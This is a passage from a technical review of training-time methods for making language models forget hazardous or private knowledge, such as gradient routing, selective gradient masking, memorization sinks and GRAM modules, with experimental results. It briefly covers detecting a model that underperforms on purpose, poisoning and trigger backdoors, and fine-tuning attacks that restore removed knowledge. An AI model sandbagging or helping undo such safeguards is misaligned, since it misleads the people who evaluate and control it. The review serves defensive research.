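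They also argue that gradient routing could help when dangerous and useful abilities are entangled. If a developer filters out only texts about biological weapons, the model might still learn enough from ordinary biology to help make them. Filtering out all the relevant biology would make the model useless to biologists. Gradient routing could, in principle, collect a narrower set of abilities in the designated weights, so that the developer could delete only those abilities.

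This depends on how much the designated weights absorb. If they absorb too little, the model can still work out the dangerous parts from the biology it keeps. If they absorb too much, deleting them damages the model's knowledge of legitimate biology, much as deleting the virology neurons initially damaged its performance on general text. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claim only that routing may allow a better compromise. Their experiments do not yet establish this, because filtering with a size penalty achieved nearly the same separation in the digit experiment, and they did not test how well the virology model retained other biology.

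*Selective modularity* proposes measuring entanglement directly, by finding the lowest loss a model can reach on one task while remaining incapable of another. One reason the paper gives for optimism is that human expertise can be surprisingly narrow. A pure mathematician may struggle to learn Python, for example. But an expert might still pick up a neighboring skill faster than a beginner would, and a developer running a relearning test would have to worry about the same advantage in a model.

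Another option is to leave the shared knowledge alone and isolate the tendency to misuse it. Cloud and colleagues distinguish capabilities, such as finding a flaw in a computer system, from dispositions, such as being inclined to exploit it. A security researcher and a criminal hacker have much the same capabilities, so a disposition may be easier to isolate than a capability. Cloud and colleagues tried a simple version of this in a small gridworld game. The difficulty is that after deletion, the rest of the network has to take over in situations that the deleted part used to handle. Further training could help it adapt but could also bring the unwanted disposition back.

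### Tuning and performance costs

To use gradient routing, a developer has to choose which tokens to route, where to send them, how many weights to set aside, how far to reduce or reverse the other gradients, and how strongly to penalize activations. Cloud and colleagues had to tune these settings carefully to concentrate knowledge without a large loss of general performance, and they still saw a meaningful loss. Such tuning may take too much compute for large models, because the method works during pretraining, so each attempt means training a model again. Cloud and colleagues consider the loss of performance the most likely reason the approach might fail, since developers may not accept a much weaker model in exchange for a clearer internal structure.

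Routing individual tokens is also crude because it ignores the surrounding words. The virology list includes "cell", which also appears in texts about phones and prisons. A list of tokens for an abstract quality such as honesty would be even harder to find. *Selective modularity* suggests using a classifier to decide how strongly to route each passage, but notes that such passages also contain much that the model should learn normally.

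The same agenda reports two improvements. Masking weight gradients instead of activation gradients does less damage and lets the developer use more layers. Occasionally training the model with the designated weights switched off reduces the harm from deleting them. But when labels are incomplete, unlabeled hazardous text can get into the training done with those weights off, and the rest of the network then learns it.

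## Selective gradient masking: removal when some of the data is mislabeled

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues proposed a way to keep most unlabeled hazardous text out of the training done with the designated weights switched off. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), switches those weights off only for examples that are very likely harmless, and trains the whole network on anything doubtful. It reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the forget set and treats three classes of data differently:

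| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled forget | Whole network | Gradients of all other weights set to zero | Designated weights only |
| Labeled retain | Designated weights set to zero | Normal | All other weights |
| Unlabeled | Whole network | Normal | All weights |

When training ends, the developer sets the designated weights to zero permanently.

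The labeled retain data can be a small sample. Shilov and colleagues labeled a quarter of the harmless text in one experiment and a random tenth in another, and left the rest unlabeled. With a random tenth, about nine in ten of the passages that the classifier misses end up in the unlabeled data. The designated weights are active on unlabeled data, so they can learn from those passages.

### Masking weights instead of activations

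The original version of gradient routing blocked gradients at the outputs of neurons, while SGTM blocks them at the weights. A single neuron outside the designated set shows the difference. Suppose it receives an input of 1, multiplies it by an incoming weight of 2, and sends the result through an outgoing weight of 1 (ignoring the nonlinear function). A forget example produces a gradient of 0.5 at the output. The gradients elsewhere are then:

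| Place | Ordinary training | Activation masked | Weights masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Incoming weight | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Input, passed back to earlier layers | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Masking the weight gradients stops the leak through the outgoing weight. It doesn't change the signal passed back to earlier layers, so the designated weights there still get accurate gradients.

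Shilov and colleagues tested how much the leak matters by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. In one variant of SGTM, they let the outgoing weights learn from all the data. The model got better at the subjects it was meant to keep, but it kept so much biology that the overall trade-off was worse than with simple data filtering. The original gradient routing was the least efficient method, and by the end of training it had made about as much progress as a filtered model had after a fifth of its training.

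### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

To control the labeling errors, Shilov and colleagues began with an artificial task. They had a language model translate TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, into Spanish, and trained a 64-million-parameter model on both versions. The Spanish text was the forget set. In each layer, the designated weights belonged to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons. To imitate a classifier that misses some of its targets, they moved part of the Spanish text into the unlabeled data.

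Filtering quickly became less effective once it missed even a little Spanish. At every error rate above zero, SGTM removed more of the model's ability to use Spanish than either filtering or the original gradient routing did. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabeled, the SGTM model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

A high loss after deletion can be misleading if the model has only learned to avoid certain words. This was a concern with the earlier forest-story experiment. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained a small correction after deletion, with one adjustable number for each token in the vocabulary. The correction can restore words that the model had given extremely low probabilities, but it cannot teach the model Spanish grammar.

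SGTM also made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, its English was about as good as the filtered model's was 80% of the way through training. But earlier versions of the filtered model with equally weak English were better at Spanish, so general weakness does not explain the SGTM model's poor Spanish.

The researchers also simulated false alarms by labeling some English stories as Spanish. SGTM still removed more Spanish than filtering did unless the classifier caught every Spanish story, and its advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of them. But the SGTM model's English was worse than the filtered model's in most cases, especially when the labels were accurate, so SGTM is least useful to a developer with a very good classifier.

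Removing a language is an unusually favorable test because Spanish and English have far less in common than virology and medicine do. Spanish also made up about 60% of the training tokens, so the designated weights had plenty of labeled examples to specialize on.

### Measuring leakage

A loss figure does not directly show how much Spanish the rest of the network learned from the unlabeled stories. Shilov and colleagues converted it into an equivalent amount of text:

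1. Train ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, and record how well each predicts Spanish.
2. Train a model with SGTM, delete the designated weights, and measure how well it predicts Spanish.
3. Find how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to do equally well.
4. Divide that amount by the amount of unlabeled Spanish in the SGTM training data.

With 20% of the Spanish unlabeled, the SGTM model saw 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000, so

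leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, since the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

A leakage of 0.007 corresponds to 965,000 tokens, which could account for more than 0.7% of the Spanish the model knew, because the first million tokens of a language teach a model much more than the hundredth million. The researchers also left out the vocabulary correction in these measurements, so some of the apparent forgetting may be word suppression. In that case, the true leakage would be higher.

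Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 18, 34 and 64 million parameters, whatever share of the Spanish was unlabeled. This happened even though the designated part was the same size in every model, and so made up a smaller share of the larger ones. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled.

This is encouraging, but the larger models also trained on more text. The number of training steps rose about eightfold from the smallest model to the largest, so the leakage ratio would have to fall by the same factor just to keep the absolute amount of leaked Spanish constant. The absolute amount may be what matters. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning by Souly and colleagues (2025), which found that the number of malicious training examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow.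 Shilov and colleagues use this finding to argue against filtering, but it also means that a falling ratio is not enough to show that SGTM becomes safer with scale.

### Which weights unlabeled examples change

The low leakage fits the absorption hypothesis that unlabeled examples mostly update the designated weights once those weights have specialized. To examine the mechanism, Shilov and colleagues took a bilingual model trained with perfect labels and ran new English and Spanish stories through it without masking. For each story, they measured the size of the gradient relative to the size of the weights, separately for the designated weights and the other weights.

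Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the designated weights than in the rest, and English stories did the opposite. The designated weights also responded much more strongly to Spanish than to English. Absorption predicts both results.

The rest of the network fits the hypothesis less well. Its gradients were only slightly smaller for Spanish than for English, so unlabeled Spanish would still have changed its weights considerably. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the changes may matter more than their size, but they did not test this. They also took the measurements after training with perfect labels, whereas absorption has to work with missing labels and from early in training, before the designated weights have fully specialized. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues still listed investigating absorption directly as an open question.

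### Removing biology from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They labeled each article with only its highest-scoring topic from Wikipedia's automatic topic labels. The forget set was the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. This labeling already produces errors, so none had to be added. For example, an article on a disease may explain a good deal of cell biology but be labeled only as medicine.

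The experiment compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The results are given as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model trained on everything would do equally well after 5% of its training.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
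|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The related subjects are those the strict filter removes, and the general subjects are culture, geography, history and society. The penalties for filtering are negative on general subjects because the filtered models trained for the same number of steps, with more of those steps on general subjects.

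SGTM removed the most biology. An ordinary model matched SGTM's biology performance after 1% of its training and the weak filter's after about 5%. SGTM reduced performance on general subjects only slightly, by 5% or 6% on the researchers' two estimates, but the difference from the weak filter was about 15 percentage points. SGTM also did much more damage than the weak filter to performance in medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

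Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM still offers the better trade-off, because at any given level of performance on the related subjects, the SGTM model performed worse on biology than the filtered models. This comparison uses versions of the filtered models from partway through training, which a developer would not normally release. Someone choosing between the finished models would have to decide whether removing more biology is worth the loss of medical knowledge. Shilov and colleagues concede that the high penalties for both filters might make filtering look practical here, but they worry that much larger models may learn a dangerous subject from very few overlooked examples.

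Two further checks support the result. The loss rose moderately across many biology tokens, so a few extreme failures do not explain the average. The overall pattern was the same when the researchers removed articles on the military and warfare instead.

Before deletion, the complete model is weak at biology, which is a problem for a developer who might want to offer it to vetted biologists. In the main version, where only the small designated part learns from labeled biology, the complete model had an 85% penalty on the subject. A looser version had four times as many designated neurons and also let biology update the embeddings and the MLPs' outgoing weights. Its biology penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after, so the complete model was more useful, but the model left after deletion kept more biology than either filtered model.

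### Relearning biology

Shilov and colleagues next fine-tuned all the weights of each model on equal parts biology and other text, until it predicted biology text as well as the ordinary model did. For comparison, they included the ordinary model after post-hoc unlearning with RMU.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
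| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so the SGTM model needed about two-thirds of that amount to recover. This is strong evidence that SGTM had removed most of the knowledge, whereas RMU had mainly hidden it.

A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly. To test this, the researchers took earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose general performance was about equal to SGTM's or slightly worse, and fine-tuned them on biology in the same way. SGTM recovered in about as many steps as the weak filter, but kept an advantage over the strict filter for roughly the first 100 steps. General weakness therefore does not explain SGTM's resistance to relearning, but it may explain its small lead over the weak filter.

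SGTM's biology loss also fell faster at first than the weak filter's. The researchers take this as a sign that the deletion removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

### The case for filtering

The Wikipedia filters were simple, and filtering has worked well at a much larger scale. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They first had to fix the WMDP biology test, because a model could score 46% by choosing the longest answer. On questions where the model rated each answer separately, the strongest filter lowered the score from 36.3% to 24.4%, close to the score from guessing. On a harder-to-guess subset of the multiple-choice questions, the score fell only from 43.0% to 35.4%. The average score on general tests hardly changed.

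The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker, but they expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

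Shilov and colleagues object that the filter flagged 98% of the documents on the unwanted subject (its recall), but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that subject (its precision). They attribute these figures to the hazardous-biology classifier, but the figures are for the keyword list that is applied before it. Adding the classifier reduced the share of documents removed from the last stage of training from 9.4% to 5.0%. The criticism still partly holds, because the data for the first and much longer stage of the main models' training was filtered with the keyword list alone. O'Brien and colleagues consider better precision a tractable engineering problem.

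Low precision wastes useful text, but routing is mainly meant to help with hazardous text that the filter misses. The 98% recall does not show how many hazardous pages contain none of the keywords, because the keyword list had already flagged every ordinary web page in the test.

Filtering can also target individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In one version, the model can read a medical token but does not learn to predict it. In the other, a placeholder replaces the token. With the placeholder, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) was as poor at medical text as an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less compute. When whole documents were filtered instead, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size.

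Rathi and Radford also flipped some of the labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the classifier to remove anything remotely suspicious. Large models can still learn the harmless subjects from the remaining data, although performance drops somewhat on all subjects.

This work weakens the Wikipedia experiment's case for SGTM. If a medical article contains a few paragraphs on cell biology, a filter that works on whole articles must keep or discard all of it, but a token filter could remove just those paragraphs. Neither group compared SGTM with token filtering. Rathi and Radford themselves call filtering a "blunt instrument" and suggest routing as one way for a model to organize its own capabilities without an accurate external classifier.

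### The case for routing

The online essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* gives three reasons to prefer routing. The best supported is that routing tolerates missing labels, because of absorption. The SGTM results support this, and Roland and colleagues also found that at 800 million parameters, with half the labels missing, their modular model removed more than filtering did.

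The essay's second argument is that routing is more flexible than filtering. Covering every combination of four dangerous subjects would take 16 filtered models but only one routed model. For this to work, the routed model must perform well on each subject before deletion, in addition to losing it cleanly afterward, and SGTM's model did poorly on biology before deletion.

The third argument is that a developer could monitor a model by gradually turning down the weights that hold some body of knowledge and watching how its behavior changes. For example, if a model did better on a dangerous-capability test after losing its knowledge of how developers run such tests, it might have been underperforming on purpose. Filtering doesn't allow this comparison within one model. But the idea depends on the designated weights holding most of the relevant knowledge, and nobody in this exchange had tried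 it on a model that was hiding its abilities.

In a reply to the essay, Sanderson argued that leading laboratories will probably choose the method that performs best, which favors filtering. Filtering did perform better in the Wikipedia results, where it improved performance on general subjects, while SGTM did as well on them as a model trained with 5% or 6% less compute. Sanderson thought the main benefit of routing was that it is more feasible, since labeling part of the data is much easier than finding all the dangerous text.

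Another commenter expected the designated weights to pass what they learn back to earlier layers through their gradients. SGTM largely prevents this for labeled examples by blocking updates to all the other weights in every layer. It does not block these updates for unlabeled examples, where it relies on absorption.

A developer could also combine the methods by filtering out clearly dangerous text and routing the doubtful cases. This would leave fewer labeled examples for the designated weights to specialize on, and it is unclear how many they need. Shilov and colleagues point out that biology's 3.7% share of the Wikipedia data is probably already higher than the share of truly dangerous material in ordinary training data. They could not run tests such as WMDP because their models were too small to give meaningful scores.

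### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

Neither data filtering nor routing stops a user from putting the missing information into the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that even a model that has perfectly forgotten something can behave as if it knew it after reading about it, so developers will still need to filter content while the model is in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a model with a search tool can retrieve the information itself, so the user may not have to find it.

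O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models performed well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, further training that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, largely prevented this, including in filtered models. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. Shilov and colleagues did not run such a test on SGTM but expect it to have the same weakness.

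How much this matters depends on who runs the model. A company that hosts it can monitor prompts and search results. In a discussion of the post presenting Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues' modular method, one person argued that removal would remain useful even if a model could use a large amount of virology text to work out how to make a biological weapon. The developer could flag that text before the model gave dangerous instructions, they argued, and the user would have to pay for the model to process millions of tokens. Rathi and Radford add that a model that has to reason through an unfamiliar subject gives a monitor more to examine. O'Brien and colleagues even see an advantage for hosted models, since a company could give only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

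None of this monitoring exists for a downloaded model. O'Brien and colleagues point out, however, that a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help. They deliberately made their questions easy for a nonexpert who had the abstract, so the filtered models needed little more than reading comprehension to answer them. A technical protocol that assumes years of laboratory training would be a harder test of whether a document can make up for what the model never learned.

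## Memorization sinks: neurons set aside for particular texts and facts

Selective gradient masking reserves one group of weights for one broad subject, but requests for removal are often much narrower. A publisher may want a model to forget one book, or a person may want it to forget their phone number. The developer can't predict which of millions of documents will lead to such a request, and giving each document its own neurons would make the model impractically large. Memorization sinks avoid this growth by letting documents share neurons in different combinations.

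### Why memorized text is hard to cut out

Language models can memorize passages that appear many times in their training data. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested how hard it is to remove such passages from an ordinary model. They trained a 344-million-parameter model on 20,000 children's stories that each appeared once and 100 that each appeared 128 times. In another version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They used two existing methods to find the neurons most responsible for the repeated text and switched those neurons off. Removing the stories damaged the model's general performance more than removing the random strings did.

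A repeated story has the same grammar and vocabulary as other stories, so a model can memorize it by slightly adjusting features it already uses. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in a simplified two-layer network, training favors this over storing the story separately, because it tends toward the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Raising one weight from 0 to 1 to change the output by 1 adds 1 to that sum, while getting the same change by raising ten weights from 0 to 0.1 each adds 0.1.

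They next tried a simple form of gradient routing, in which the repeated stories trained one set of MLP neurons and all other stories trained the rest. The model predicted new stories clearly worse than an ordinary model did, and deleting the designated neurons made it worse still, because the other neurons had learned while those were active. For example, if the designated neurons add 0.2 to an output that should be 1, the others learn to supply 0.8, and deletion leaves the output at 0.8.

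### How the sinks fill up

With memorization sinks, some neurons in each MLP are active for all text. The others form a pool, and each document activates only a fixed selection from it. In the larger experiments, the training program computes an ID from the document's tokens and uses it to pick the pool neurons pseudo-randomly, so the same text gets the same neurons whenever it appears. The method doesn't block any gradients, so each document updates all the neurons active for it, including the shared ones.

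The text collects in the sinks because training on other documents interferes with them less. Suppose each appearance of a story adds 1 unit of memory to a neuron, and each training step on another text that uses the neuron removes 0.02. With 40 other steps between appearances, a shared neuron, which every text uses, loses 0.8 and keeps 0.2. A sink neuron that is active for 30% of texts loses 0.24 and keeps 0.76. As with absorption, the shared neurons then have little left to learn from the story, and whatever they had memorized of it fades. They keep grammar because almost every text reinforces it. Because the selection of active sinks changes from text to text, the shared neurons also don't learn to rely on particular sinks.

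After training, the developer switches off the whole pool. In the small model, the pool was 30% of the MLP neurons. With the pool off, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. On the repeated stories, an ordinary model's loss was close to zero, while the loss with the pool off was about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them.

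Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one and two billion tokens, mostly general text with a small set of repeated stories. Dropping the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and new ones. A substantial part of the memorization may therefore have stayed in the shared weights, and they left testing whether an attacker could extract it for later work.

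### A switch for each article

Switching off the whole pool removes everything in it. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) tie each selection of sinks to a named source so that one document can be removed at a time. They call such models NULLs. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, treating each article as its own source. Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, and each article activated 100 of those sinks.

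When someone uses the model, the system compares the prompt with all the sources and activates the sinks of the closest one. To make the model unlearn an article without changing any weights, the developer blocks that article's selection of sinks. For prompts closest to that article, the system then activates the next-closest article's sinks.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the average probability of several plausible wrong ones. Switching off an article's neurons sharply reduced the model's knowledge of facts that only that article had taught it. The model retained facts that also appeared in other articles, and facts that a model retrained without the article could still predict. Two standard methods for removing knowledge after training reduced knowledge of the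 shared facts about as fast as knowledge of the article's own facts.

A source can also be a larger collection. In another experiment, the seven Harry Potter books were one source, and each of 5,000 clusters of web pages was another. With the Harry Potter sinks off, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model that had never seen them. It also relearned the books about as fast as that model learned them, whereas fine-tuning took at most 10 steps to undo a post-hoc removal method. The model averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

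In NULLs, text that the developer may later want to remove always updates the shared weights. In GRAM, the modular method of Roland and colleagues, labeled text on a removable subject updates the shared weights only some of the time, with a probability of 0.3 or 0.5 in the main experiments. Roland and colleagues call this difference potentially important but did not compare the methods experimentally.

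The stricter rule probably matters most for broad subjects. NULLs relies on other texts to overwrite what the shared neurons memorize, which works well for a detail that appears in one article. But virology papers repeat many of the same facts. In the example above, a fact that returns after 5 steps instead of 40 loses only 0.1 between appearances, so the shared neurons keep most of it.

### Redirecting corrupted data after training

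The same weakness appears in image classifiers. *Memorization Sinks* builds on example-tied dropout, which gives each training image its own selection of neurons. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reports that dropping these neurons reduced a model's agreement with deliberately wrong labels from 99% to 3% on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. Random labeling errors have nothing in common, so each has to be memorized separately. But an attacker can add the same small pattern, or trigger, to many images and give them all the same wrong label. These images all reinforce the same rule, so the shared neurons learn it.

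Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, address both kinds of corruption in a finished model, even when the developer has found only some of the bad images. Retraining without the known ones is not enough, because the undiscovered ones teach the fault again. REM works as follows:

1. Add new neurons with random weights.
2. Train the original network to stop giving the wrong answers on the known bad images, without using any other data.
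3. Repair the damage by fine-tuning on all the data, including the bad images. All the known bad images use the same selection of new neurons, while every other image gets a random selection. Meanwhile, keep training the original network against the wrong answers.
4. Delete the new neurons.

The neurons in the common selection learn the corruption. An undiscovered bad image has a random selection, but it usually includes some of these neurons. They can probably produce part of the wrong answer, so the original network has less to relearn.

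Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 CIFAR10 images with random wrong labels, swaps between two classes, or a trigger. The table shows average accuracy over all three types, with between 10% and 100% of the bad images known:

| Method | Corrupted images | Clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the known bad images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Example-tied dropout alone | 57.0% | 88.0% |
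| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Training only against wrong answers (step 2), without the redirection, gave 64.8% and 87.6%, so the new neurons contribute a good deal. However, these are ten-class classifiers, and a trigger is a much simpler pattern than a field of knowledge. Schoepf and colleagues expect the same divide in language models, where verbatim memorization is fairly easy to prevent during training but the learning of concepts is not.

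### How many items fit

With 8,000 sink neurons and 100 assigned to each article, only 80 articles could have separate sets of neurons. In the Wikipedia model, each sink neuron is shared by about 75,000 articles on average. But any two articles share only about one neuron, so selecting different neurons can still change the model's knowledge.

Permanently deleting an article is harder, because setting its 100 sinks to zero would also remove about one sink from every other article. After 55 deletions, about half the pool would be gone. Ghosal and colleagues mention this option but tested only switching sinks off, which leaves the article's information in the weights. Someone who had downloaded the model and knew how it assigns sinks could switch the article back on. NULLs is therefore better suited to models that a company runs on its own servers.

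Separate sets of weights avoid this problem but allow far fewer items. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) put the personal data of 1,200 fictional people into models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own 5% of the eligible weights, a size that allows at most 20 groups. A simple unlearning method restricted to the weights assigned to the data left fewer email addresses recoverable after further fine-tuning than three existing methods did. For phone and driver's license numbers, it resisted recovery no better than the best of the three.

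The number of weights also limits how much a model can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier research. At 3.6 bits, a 1-billion-parameter model could hold 600 bits for each of 6 million articles. Picking one name out of a million takes about 20 bits, so the model could store at most about 30 such facts per article, and only if it stored nothing else.

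Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect of crowding using a quarter of the Wikipedia articles. When they shrank the pool so that selections overlapped more, the model learned fewer article-specific facts, and slightly more of those facts leaked into the shared neurons. They also increased the number of sinks per article from 50 to 250 while keeping the overlap constant. This raised the average ratio of right-answer to wrong-answer probability from about 1 to 5.8 when the article's sinks were on, but had no consistent effect when they were off. Crowding therefore seems to limit what the model learns more than what the developer can remove.

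### Paraphrased and implied facts

Switching off the sink neurons for a source removes more than the model's memory of its exact wording. With the Harry Potter sinks off, the model did no better on reworded questions about the books than a model never trained on the books.

Paraphrases elsewhere in the training data are a bigger problem. If a document's ID depends on its exact tokens, a copy with one changed word gets different sinks. The original method still worked when 10% of the appearances of repeated texts had the wrong ID, but it worked much less well at 50%. NULLs is designed to keep a fact that several articles contain. That is reasonable for a copyright claim against one article, but not for a private address that appears on five websites. The developer would have to find all five sources and switch off their sinks, and the shared neurons might have learned the address anyway.

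A fact that a model no longer stores may also be deducible from facts it still stores. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give the example of a fictional woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. If a model no longer stores that fact but still stores that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father, the missing fact can be deduced from the other two. They define deep unlearning as removing enough facts that the target no longer follows from the rest. In this example, also removing either of the other two facts would be enough. They tested four post-hoc methods on a network of 100 fictional people. The methods either left the target deducible or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts while removing a single target fact.

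Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, choose the extra facts more carefully. They search the model for chains of facts that imply the target and estimate the model's confidence in each fact. They then choose, from the sets of facts whose removal would break every chain, the one with the lowest total confidence. Suppose one chain needs facts A and B, another needs C and B, and the confidences are 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.8 for C. Removing either B alone or both A and C would break both chains, but the method chooses B because its confidence is 0.6, while A and C total 1.7.

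They tested this on 100 facts about Harry Potter characters in each of two models. The table gives results for one of the five unlearning methods they used. A score of 1 for broken chains means that none of the tested chains still supports its target.

| Facts removed | Chains broken, Qwen3.5-27B | Nearby answers unchanged | Chains broken, Gemma4-31B | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
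| Target only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Target and selected facts | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

Selecting the facts preserves much more of the surrounding knowledge, but on Gemma it leaves many chains at least partly intact. It also becomes less effective with more targets. On Qwen, the five methods' average score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

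Memorization sinks would not solve this problem by themselves. The supporting facts may come from many sources, and widely repeated ones, such as who is married to whom in a famous series, would probably be stored in the shared neurons, which can't be switched off. In the Wikipedia test, NULLs removed the article's influence, as intended, but kept the facts that a model retrained without the article could still infer. This would not be enough for someone who wanted those facts removed too.

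## GRAM: one model whose capabilities can be switched on and off

Memorization sinks suit narrow requests, such as forgetting one article. A company that wants to offer virology capabilities only to vetted laboratories has to handle a few broad subjects and needs several versions of the model at once. With data filtering, it would have to train each version from scratch. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues at Anthropic and AE Studio, an AI consulting company, presented GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which produces all the versions in one training run. Each subject has its own module, which the developer can switch on or off for each user.

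### A large core and small modules

GRAM gives each subject its own weights, as DEMix does, but every token also passes through a large shared core. In each layer, the core is an ordinary MLP, and the developer adds a smaller MLP beside it for each removable subject. The layer adds up their outputs:

output = m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + m_N E_N(x)

Here x is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch set to 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. For a virologist, the company would set the virology module's switch to 1 and the other modules' switches to 0. The core supplies grammar and general knowledge, so a module only has to learn what is specific to its subject.

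GRAM has no learned router. The label on each batch of training data determines which modules run and which weights learn. The developer adjusts this with three settings:

- Auxiliary spread is the probability that a batch on a removable subject also updates the core, along with the attention heads and other shared weights. The subject's module learns from every such batch. With a spread of 0.3, 100 batches of virology text would all train the virology module, and about 30 of them would also train the core.
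- Core robustness is the probability that a batch of general text also switches on and trains one randomly chosen module. This gets the core used to working both with and without a module.
- The auxiliary factor sets how often the batches on a subject appear. With a factor of 3, the model trains on virology text three times as often as it otherwise would, and on less general text to keep the total computation the same.

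### Compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios, the measure used in the DEMix comparison. To calculate them, they first train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls. They then look up when the baseline had the same loss as the model they are testing:

compute ratio = baseline steps needed to reach that loss / steps in the baseline's full training run

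For example, if the baseline trained for 10,000 steps and had reached the tested model's loss by step 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. To read off the step, the researchers fit a smooth curve to the baseline's losses:

loss after s steps = A × (s + s₀)^(−α)

where A, s₀ and α are constants for that subject. The fitted curve keeps falling forever, so a model that beats the finished baseline gets a ratio above 1.

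The ratio makes different subjects and model sizes comparable, but it can make a small difference in loss look large. Suppose A = 10, s₀ = 0 and α = 0.1. The baseline's loss is then 4.19 at step 6,000 and 3.98 at step 10,000. A model with a ratio of 0.6 has a loss only 5% higher than the baseline's and gives the correct next token about 19% less probability on average, so the ratio does not mean that the model has lost 40% of its knowledge of the subject.

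Even a model that never trained on a subject scores well above zero on it, because much of what the model learns from general text helps it predict any text. The scores for removed subjects are therefore most informative when compared with those of a model trained on filtered data.

### Switching off story topics

The first test used the 48-topic collection of children's stories on which DEMix did so badly. Roland and colleagues trained a 26-million-parameter model with modules for four topics and compared it with five filtered models, one trained on the other 44 topics alone and four trained on those plus one of the removable topics. Roland and colleagues give these compute ratios:

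| Topic | Filtered out | GRAM, all modules off | GRAM, topic's module on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Alien encounters | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Switching off a module had almost the same effect as never training on its topic. Neither had much effect on the topic of bygone eras, presumably because other stories contain most of what a model needs to write about the past.

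The writing samples also show the difference. One prompt described a boy, Samuel, who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, the model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, Samuel saw tiny silver robots working in the fields.

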